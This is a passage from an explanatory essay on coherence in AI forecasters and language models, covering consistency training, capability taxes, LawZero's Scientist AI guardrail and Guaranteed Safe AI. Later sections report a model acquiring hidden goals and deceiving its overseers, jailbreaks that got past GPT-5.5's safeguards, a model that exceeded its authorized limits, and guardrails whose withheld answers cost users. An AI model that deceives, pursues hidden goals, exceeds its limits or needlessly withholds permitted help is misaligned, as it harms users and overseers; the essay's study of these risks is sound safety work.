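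| Rule used for correction | Violation of that rule, before and after | Average violation of ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correction made forecasts follow the rule it used more closely, but it did not reliably improve them in other ways. Correcting for negation more than doubled violations of another rule, that P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B), and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for the other two rules improved accuracy slightly, but Paleka and colleagues do not consider those gains reliable. Averaging a model's answers to several questions would remove some random error anyway, so the gains may have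 little to do with coherence.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from each corrected group, and that answer can get worse while the group improves. If GPT-4o-mini is worse at negated questions than at the originals, mixing in its answers to the negated questions would make the returned answer worse even as the group improved.

The method doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it uses. Suppose a question, its paraphrase and a paraphrase of the paraphrase get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The system corrects each question using the next one along, so the first becomes about 0.55 and the second about 0.65, still about 0.1 apart. Further rounds shrink the gap but need many more model calls. Using all ten rules takes 49 calls per question in the first round, and r nested rounds take 49^r, or about 5.8 million for four rounds. Paleka and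 colleagues estimate that, with a cheap model, one round would cost about 2 cents per question and four would cost 2,500 dollars. They therefore tested only a few rules.

Among the forecasters studied, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the data and the measure. So consistency can indicate that a forecaster is good, even though making a particular forecaster more consistent did not reliably improve it. The measure is also easy to game, because a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies all three rules in the table.

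Dragonevskiy tried a one-step correction on a small model and found the opposite pattern. Reconciling each statement with its negation raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, while reconciling two wordings of the same statement lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. The theorem doesn't rule out a drop in accuracy, which here means the share of answers on the right side of 0.5. For example, if a true statement gets a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.1 in the other, one answer is right. Averaging them to 0.35 makes both wrong, even though the Brier score falls from 0.97 to 0.85.

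Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the output of a repeatedly corrected forecaster. This would be a form of amortized inference, since the trained model would need only one call per answer.

### Why predicting text leaves answers dependent on phrasing

Ordinary training on more text may not remove these contradictions, as Dragonevskiy's corpus of two disagreeing writers showed. The size of the contradiction depends on ρ, the correlation between writer and style. The writer who asserts the claim uses the first style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and the one who denies it uses that style with probability (1 − ρ)/2. If ρ is 0.4, these are 0.7 and 0.3. The two produce equal amounts of text, so Bayes' rule gives the chance that a text in the first style comes from the writer who asserts the claim:

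(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

A perfect predictor of this corpus therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a question in the first style and 0.3 after a question in the second. A trader who buys one ticket on the claim at 0.3 and sells one at 0.7 makes a guaranteed profit of 0.4. In general, the guaranteed profit equals ρ.

Scale doesn't help, because these are already the best possible predictions. Better prediction can even create the contradiction, since a model too weak to tell the styles apart would answer 0.5 to both questions. The contradiction arises because text prediction scores each context separately and never compares the model's answers about the same claim in two contexts. *Position* (2026) makes a similar observation about most objectives for language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and proposes adding a term that scores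 answers together.

Dragonevskiy accepts that using style to predict text is correct reasoning, so he requires equal prices only for wordings that a developer has declared equivalent. For example, a user's choice between English and Russian gives no information about a mountain's height.

That seems right for most facts, but developers still have to judge when a difference in wording matters. Someone who asks about an injury using the exact medical term may already have seen a doctor, which could justify a different probability.

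### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy's experiments provide the comparison that is missing for text prediction. He had set a rule to end the project if the median guaranteed profit within one question format was below 0.05 in every model, and his earlier measurements met that condition. He continued because the contradictions for negated statements and between formats were larger, and he trained models to reduce them.

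In the first experiment, he fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways on identical data. He trained the control only to answer factual questions correctly. For the other version, he added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible trader, who could make two kinds of bet. The first is on a statement and its negation, and earns half the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. The second is on two formats of the same question, and earns half the difference between the answers, so the 0.7 and 0.3 in the two-writer example would give a profit of 0.2.

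The penalty nearly eliminated the trader's profits from negation, but two of the four runs collapsed. A model can avoid losing to the trader by answering 0.5 to everything or by giving extreme answers that agree with each other but have nothing to do with the truth, and Dragonevskiy saw both.

The second experiment added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared error on statements whose truth is known. If a model assigns 0.5 to both a true statement and its negation, the trader earns nothing, but the squared error is 0.25 on each. In the table comparing the versions, the "facts and trader" column comes from the first experiment, with four runs. The other columns come from the second, with ten runs of each trained version.

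| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and trader | Facts, trader and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Profit from transitivity, not trained (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

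With the calibration term, the model became far more coherent and was about as accurate as the control. Eight of the ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's stability test, and one of the other two missed it very narrowly. He also put less weight on the trader this time and kept the best checkpoint from each run, so the calibration term may not account for all of the improvement. A version with the original weight was also stable, so the lower weight can't be the whole explanation, but every version in this experiment kept the best checkpoint.

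A later test separated the effect of the trader from that of the calibration term. Calibration alone reduced the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118, but it did not reduce the profit on contradictions between formats, which was 0.137. The improvement across formats therefore came from the trader, as the argument about the missing comparison predicts.

Training on facts alone raised the model's accuracy by 28 points but made it less coherent on every type of bet in the table.

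Unlike the corrections in ArbitrageForecaster, the training carried over to a rule it had not used. Transitivity bets combine three comparisons, such as A is higher than B, B is higher than C, and A is higher than C. Profits from these bets were tiny before training and fell further after it. The effect also held when the wording changed. In Phi-3.5, a model from another family, the median profit with a negation phrase absent from training was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for that model's control. The profit was practically zero with the phrase used in training, so some of what the model learned was specific to the wording.

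These experiments used a program that already had a list of the valid bets. The trader would not have such a list for open-ended text, so Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to find the bets itself. The network chose among four genuine bets and four decoys, which could never guarantee a profit, and its input didn't label which were which. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine bets, up from about half. The language model became about as coherent as it did with the perfect trader, but accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower, at about 74%.

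Results at 7 billion parameters were less stable. The penalty removed the profit from negation and halved the profit across formats, but one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly failed the stability test. Four further runs with a weaker trader or a stronger calibration term avoided the problem. These runs are too few to say much about larger models, but they suggest the settings need adjusting at each size.

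Low exploitability is also a poor target by itself, because a model can achieve it by being overconfident. The 7-billion-parameter model partly did so before any of this training. Dragonevskiy measured confidence on a scale from 0 for a probability of 50% to 1 for complete certainty. Nearly all the averages were close to 1, and even the 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of statement. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 95% or 5%.

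This evidence is promising, but it comes from one author's preprint, which has had no outside peer review. Only his own dated files show that he chose the criteria before each run. All the statements came from templates, the models were small, and transfer to ordinary text remains untested. The trained models are not guaranteed to be coherent on new questions, but they cost less to run because they answer in a single call.

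### Which answer should change?

When two answers conflict, at least one has to change, but consistency alone does not determine which. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rules it states about its own behavior predict what it does. If the model says it refuses certain requests but complies with one, training can fix the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the stated rule. Both results are equally consistent, but the difference matters to a developer who cares about the refusals.

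Most methods avoid the problem by holding one side fixed. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) fixes the model's response to a plain prompt and trains the model to respond the same way when the prompt also contains an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about the answer the user wants or a wrapper meant to get around its safety training. One version trained the model to match the response, and another to match its internal activity on the plain prompt. Matching responses gave the stronger defense against jailbreaks, while matching activity had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. This training is close to the comparison across wordings that Dragonevskiy says text prediction lacks, but it only teaches the model to repeat its response to the plain prompt, even when that response is wrong.

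Developers usually train a reward model only on finished answers, so its scores partway through an answer mean little. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds a penalty for the squared difference between each partial score and the final one. The penalty treats the final score as a fixed target, so it does not pull that score toward the partial ones. If answers that begin the same way end up scoring 1 half the time and 0 the other half, the partial score that minimizes the penalty is 0.5, the average final score. A coherent forecaster's predictions also equal the average of where they may end up, which TabPFN does not guarantee. The method needs no new labels or network components.

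*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge whether something complies with a set of rules. A model's verdict on the whole set should follow from its verdicts on the individual rules. The researchers first tried fine-tuning a model on examples of consistent judgments, but these were hard to produce because the models contradicted themselves so often, and the training generalized poorly to new scenarios. They then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict on the whole set was consistent with the verdicts a frozen copy of the original model gave on the individual rules. Using a frozen copy prevents the model from earning the reward by changing the verdicts on individual rules.

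The choice of reward also matters. *CLARity* (2025), which trains models to reason consistently, tested a reward that checked responses for fixed text patterns. Accuracy on the validation questions dropped by 11.4%, as the model learned to write short, formulaic responses that matched the patterns. *CC-LEARN* (2025) instead rewards a model for its accuracy on a group of related questions taken together, so the model gains nothing by being consistently wrong. On all five benchmarks, this method scored at least as high on a strict measure of consistency as rewarding each question separately.

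When correct answers aren't available for training, some methods reward agreement among a model's answers. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples several attempts at a problem and rewards low entropy in the final answers, and extends it across languages. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. Ten attempts that split seven to three have an entropy of 0.88 bits, while ten identical answers have zero, even if they are all wrong. The reward is therefore the same for a model that has learned the solution and one that consistently makes the same mistake. Earlier work cited in the paper still found that this kind of training can improve reasoning.

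### Learning from agreement without labels

Several methods that use no correct answers have matched fine-tuning on correct ones. They include debate between copies of a model, repeated training on a model's own answers, and a search for answers that predict each other well. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain this by arguing that all of these methods exactly or approximately maximize one quantity, which they call coherence.

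Coherence here means the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, rather than consistency with the probability axioms. It is calculated by having the model predict each answer with the earlier questions and answers in view. Suppose a model is asked whether whales are mammals and whether they have gills. It gives a probability of 0.55 that whales are mammals. It gives a probability of 0.15 that they have gills if they are mammals, and 0.98 if they are not. The overall probability of gills is then 0.55 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.98, or about 0.52. If the model answered each question separately, it would say that whales are mammals and have gills, but it gives that combination a probability of only 0.08. The most probable combination, and therefore the most coherent, is that whales are mammals without gills, at 0.47.

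Considering the answers together therefore corrects one of them without any label, using information already in the pretrained model about how the two answers relate. But the second most probable combination, a non-mammal with gills, has a probability of 0.44, so slightly different probabilities would have produced two answers that were consistent but both wrong.

With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to compare. Qiu and colleagues propose repeatedly choosing one question and drawing a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others. Under mild conditions, this process comes to favor highly coherent sets of answers. Like ArbitrageForecaster, it uses a lot of computation, because each draw needs another model call with the other answers in the prompt, but a developer can then train a model on the result.

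Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The learner needs some preference for simple answers, or it will fit the labels and generalize badly. The theorem covers methods that treat answers as simple when they are easy to predict under some prior. Among these methods, the prior closest to the distribution that produced the data gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available in practice.

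The theory assumes that the probability of a set of answers does not depend on the order in which the model predicts them. This assumption closely resembles the exchangeability that Mittal and colleagues found hard to build into transformers. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the assumption holds for real language models. Their experiments are preliminary and do not compare the method directly with other ways of preferring simple answers.

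The account also implies that self-improvement will fail where the pretrained model is a poor guide to the truth. Dragonevskiy notes that someone who consistently believes the Earth is flat loses nothing to a trader who bets only on logic. That person's answers also predict each other well, so maximizing coherence could worsen a model's answers about the Earth if it had learned mostly from flat-Earth texts.

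## Safety proposals that accept a capability tax

Training can remove many of a model's contradictions, but it cannot guarantee that none remain. To get that guarantee, or any other safety property, a developer may have to give up some performance, compute or usefulness, a sacrifice known as a capability tax. Some AI safety researchers think the sacrifice is worthwhile, and their proposals differ in how much coherence they would provide in return.

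### What developers pay

The idea of a capability tax comes from work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In a 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano discussed the "alignment tax", which is whatever developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. He distinguished reducing the tax through research from getting developers to accept it. A capability tax is the same idea applied to any safety property, including coherence.

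Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the burden of aligning a model into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax makes the finished system worse at its tasks. A development tax is the researchers' time, computation and payments for human feedback that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a capable model is safe enough to release.

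A method can have a small tax of one kind and a large tax of another. Dragonevskiy's small models became far more coherent without losing accuracy, so they had almost no performance tax, but some training runs collapsed and had to start again with other settings. Probabilistic circuits have a large performance tax when used to predict text. Customers notice a worse product immediately, while the developer can absorb the other taxes if it has enough money and its rivals are not too close behind.

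The main argument for accepting a capability tax is that a proof about an architecture covers every input, including those never tested, though only for the property proved. Even millions of test questions without a failure show only that a model will probably fail rarely on similar questions.

Some uses also need only one trustworthy component. A company could let an unconstrained model write code and send emails, and use a separate system only to estimate whether each action would cause harm. That system wouldn't have to write well or please users, but it would have to be accurate. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day, a checker that wrongly blocks 1% of them causes 100 interruptions a day, and employees may soon switch it off.

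### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is a proposal for such a component from LawZero, a nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. The July 2026 version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own.

Its training data would go through a process called contextualization. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the data could include the fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but would not include the claim itself as a fact. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which the model must infer because the answer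 is not in the data.

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution you get by starting with a broad prior over explanations of the world and updating on all the data. Suppose a chemical has a prior probability of 0.2 of being toxic, and an author would call it toxic with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. After one such claim, the posterior probability that it is toxic is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. A second, independent author who makes the same claim raises this to 0.69. If the second author copied the first, the probability stays at 0.43, so it helps to record who said what and when.

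This arrangement addresses the problem in Dragonevskiy's corpus of two disagreeing writers. A model could use style to infer who wrote a text without letting the style of a user's question change its assessment of the claim. But the proposed system gives each statement its own variable, even when two statements express the same claim, so the Predictor must learn that they are equivalent. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations.

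The Predictor can answer in one pass or with the help of another trained network, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that might bear on the question. Asked whether a bridge will close this year, the Explainer might propose "the last inspection found a serious crack". Suppose the Predictor gives the crack a probability of 0.3, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 with a crack and 0.1 without one. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

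0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

A realistic question involves far too many latent statements to average over exactly, so the system samples a few small sets of them and averages the results. It can also show the user the statements it relied on.

The system uses the Predictor as a guardrail before releasing an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55%. It then estimates that releasing this figure has a 30% chance of leading to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

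Under the rule, the system returns no prediction if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it. With a threshold of 0.1, the system could release an answer that raised the log-odds by 0.09, which would increase a 1% chance of harm to 1.09%. But 50 such answers would together increase it to about 48%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that answers that pass individually could add up to a serious risk, and leave open how to divide a total risk budget among them.

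### Coherence in the limit

Scientist AI guarantees coherence only for its training target, which is a single probability distribution. Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as any function that gives each question a number between 0 and 1, so a Predictor can answer 0.6 for both rain and no rain. They require a training objective that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior's. The answers would then be coherent, but Bengio and colleagues state that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

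This is learned coherence. The design also lacks a guarantee that a language model's softmax provides, that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could in principle reproduce next-token prediction, because one can query it for the probability of each possible next token. The posterior probabilities would sum to one, but a trained Predictor estimates each one separately, so its estimates might not.

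Averaging with the Explainer would probably reduce contradictions, but it can't rule them out. In the bridge example, an average over 100 random samples would typically differ from 0.31 by about 0.03. If the Explainer proposed a statement about the city's repair budget instead of the crack, the Predictor's probabilities might imply a different answer. Potash tested seven models for the consistency that this step needs, and none was fully consistent.

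More computation should bring the Predictor closer to its target on typical questions. Bengio and colleagues assume, without proving it for a particular training method, that the share of questions with a large error shrinks toward zero as training continues. Unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, would then become rare. After any finite amount of training, however, some answers can still be badly wrong, and a search for plans that pass the guardrail might find them.

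Much of the system is also still unspecified. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm that meets them, so nobody knows how accurately a program could sort billions of documents. The model must also learn what factual statements mean in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain what many sources say, but they treat this as an assumption to test.

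Whether the Predictor could match a language model's performance depends on further assumptions. The argument about next-token prediction implies only that the converted data still contain the necessary information, not that a network could learn as much from them with the same compute. The full design also starts from scratch instead of from a pretrained language model, which would add to the development tax.

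### The argument about hidden goals

The paper's main theorem concerns a different property from coherence. Bengio and colleagues worry that a capable model could acquire goals nobody gave it and shape its answers to advance them. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes this come true by playing badly. To avoid this, training would reward the Predictor only for answers that fit a fixed set of data, never for what happens as a result of its answers.

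The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would substantially raise the risk of a specified harm even with the guardrail in place. It groups all possible Predictors by their training loss. If, before training, at most one in a billion Predictors in each group is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common in each group, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. The two starting figures are only illustrative, because nobody can currently calculate them for a real system.

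To explain why dangerous Predictors should be rare, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental health chatbot that harms 100 users, each through 100 messages that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, but this figure depends almost entirely on it. If a single mistaken belief about what harms people causes all the errors, the fraction could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues recognize that errors that share a direction would be dangerous, but argue that these should still be rare.

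Coherence plays a supporting role by making deception harder. To hide a harmful plan, a Predictor would have to underestimate the plan's danger, and that estimate would conflict with its answers about the plan's steps and their effects. Training penalizes such conflicts, so to stay consistent the Predictor would have to give many false answers, each of which would move it further from its target. Deception is still possible, because a set of false answers can be perfectly coherent.

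### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others, proposes a higher standard of evidence. Its framework requires a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can check.

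Suppose a program controls the valve that fills a water tank. In the world model, the water rises at most 2 centimeters a minute, and the specification forbids overflow. The program checks the level every minute and closes the valve if the water is within 5 centimeters of the top. A verifier can prove that the tank will not overflow, because the water will be at least 3 centimeters below the top when the valve closes. The proof holds for every starting level below the 5-centimeter mark, including levels nobody tested. But the proof depends on the world model being accurate. If a burst pipe adds 8 centimeters a minute, the tank can overflow between checks.

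The proof applies to what the program does, so it would hold even if the program's own beliefs were incoherent. Coherence matters mainly in the world model. If that model is one explicit probability distribution, all the risks calculated exactly from it will agree with each other. This is easy for a tank, but for a hospital or a national economy, it is difficult to write down how everything is related and to do exact inference.

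The two proposals therefore seek coherence in different places, and much of each has another purpose.

| Component | Contribution to coherence | Other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI: contextualized data | Provides statements about the world to be coherent about | Keeps claims separate from facts |
| Scientist AI: Bayesian target | Coherent answers if training reaches it exactly | Accuracy and honesty |
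| Scientist AI: Explainer and averaging | Brings an answer closer to its parts | Gives people reasons to inspect |
| Scientist AI: no reward for consequences | None | Prevents training from favoring hidden goals |
| Scientist AI: guardrail | None | Withholds harmful answers |
| Guaranteed Safe AI: world model | Coherent if it is one explicit distribution | Predicts the effects of actions |
| Guaranteed Safe AI: specification | None | Defines acceptable effects |
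| Guaranteed Safe AI: verifier | None for the AI's own beliefs | Proves that actions meet the specification |

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed 59 million pounds to a related program, Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The program planned to use advanced AI to help build world models and proofs for uses such as running an electricity grid. In late 2025, ARIA reportedly dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team and concentrated on the mathematical tools.

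### An unmeasured tax

Nobody has yet published the most important comparison here, between the accuracy of a working Scientist AI and that of an ordinary model trained with the same compute. The July paper contains no experiments. Only one of the three papers on LawZero's *Research* page reports experiments, and they test whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favorable magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

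LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, nevertheless claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The theory supports a narrower claim, that within this design, bringing the Predictor closer to the posterior makes it both more accurate and harder to corrupt. This leaves open whether the Predictor would be as accurate as an unconstrained model with the same budget. The announcement also describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

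The guardrail also makes the system less useful each time it withholds an answer, which benchmarks of the Predictor alone would not measure. A more cautious threshold withholds more answers. Bengio and colleagues assume that doing nothing is the safe option when the system abstains. That may not hold when a doctor is waiting for a forecast about a patient, and they note that such cases would need a separate analysis.

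### Would a safer system fall behind?

Critics argue that a system that only predicts will learn more slowly than one that acts. If hospital records show that patients who took a drug died more often, the drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients. More records of the same kind may never settle the question, but a randomized trial could. A rival system that can run its own experiments and learn from them has an advantage, much as Sutton's general methods gain from more computation.

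Bengio and colleagues reply that only the Predictor has to be passive. Its data can include the results of other people's experiments, and ordinary software around it can search databases, run simulations and pass on what it finds. People can inspect that software's goals because programmers write them explicitly. However, new documents must be contextualized before the Predictor can use them, and it cannot learn from the effects of its own answers during the same training run. The paper leaves the design of a full agent to later work, so it does not show that this arrangement would match agents that learn by trial and error.

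LawZero's more immediate answer is to sell Scientist AI as a guardrail to the companies that build those agents. A guardrail doesn't have to replace anyone's model, so the customer keeps the unconstrained model's range. This seems the most promising route to adoption, but the guardrail would still be hard to build. Judging whether a piece of code will damage a network, for example, requires understanding what the code does. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, and that training it would take the resources of a frontier AI system.

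A developer might therefore have to support two frontier models for each one it sells. If checking an action takes as much computation as choosing it, operating costs double, and averaging over 20 sets of explanations would raise them much further. Using checks that need less computation for routine actions could reduce these costs, but the system would have to recognize which actions are routine.

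Public money and donations are covering part of the development tax. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are providing 300 million Canadian dollars for researchers and computing infrastructure. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. This funding can produce a working system without any AI company giving up revenue, but it does not pay companies to run the system afterward or compensate them for losing customers who prefer an agent that never refuses.

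### Why one company may not pay alone

Competition can keep companies from accepting a capability tax even when they would all be better off if they all accepted it. Suppose two AI companies would each earn 10, and safeguards cost each of them 2. A company that skips the safeguards takes 3 in sales from a rival that uses them. It also creates a risk of accidents, which costs each company 2 on average through lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows what each would earn.

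| | Rival pays | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays | 8 each | Company 3, rival 11 |
| Company skips | Company 11, rival 3 | 6 each |

Each company earns more by skipping safeguards, whatever its rival does. But if both skip them, they earn 6 instead of the 8 they would have earned by both adopting them. A law that requires safeguards from everyone removes the advantage of skipping them. This is the strongest reply to the objection that safer systems will lose the market, and it applies to a guarantee of coherence as much as to any other safeguard.

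Regulation works only if it reaches every serious competitor and officials can check compliance, which can be difficult. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version. A guarantee by construction might help, because an inspector could confirm that a model has a certain output layer without testing millions of answers. Scientist AI's coherence is only approximate, so an inspector could not confirm it this way.

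### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers' conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how much they will give up for safety when no law requires it. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will restrict or delay its own models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news site Semafor, reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition reflects the same reasoning as the table of two companies.

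Anthropic gave up revenue that spring by keeping its Mythos model, which was unusually good at cyberattacks, from general release. OpenAI then offered the public a version of GPT-5.5, which Transformer describes as almost as good at such attacks. OpenAI relied on refusals and on vetting users who wanted the riskier features. Anthropic's decision therefore limited access only to its own model, and customers could soon get much of the same capability from OpenAI, behind safeguards of uncertain strength.

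OpenAI accepted a larger sacrifice in September when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In Leike's terms, this was a time-to-deployment tax. The decision suggests that a leading company will delay a valuable product when its own tests reveal a specific danger. Adopting an architectural guarantee requires more foresight, because the developer must accept the tax before a model has failed any test, to prevent failures that tests might never find.

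The day after that report, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, described in an Associated Press headline as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it can still undercut one that complies.
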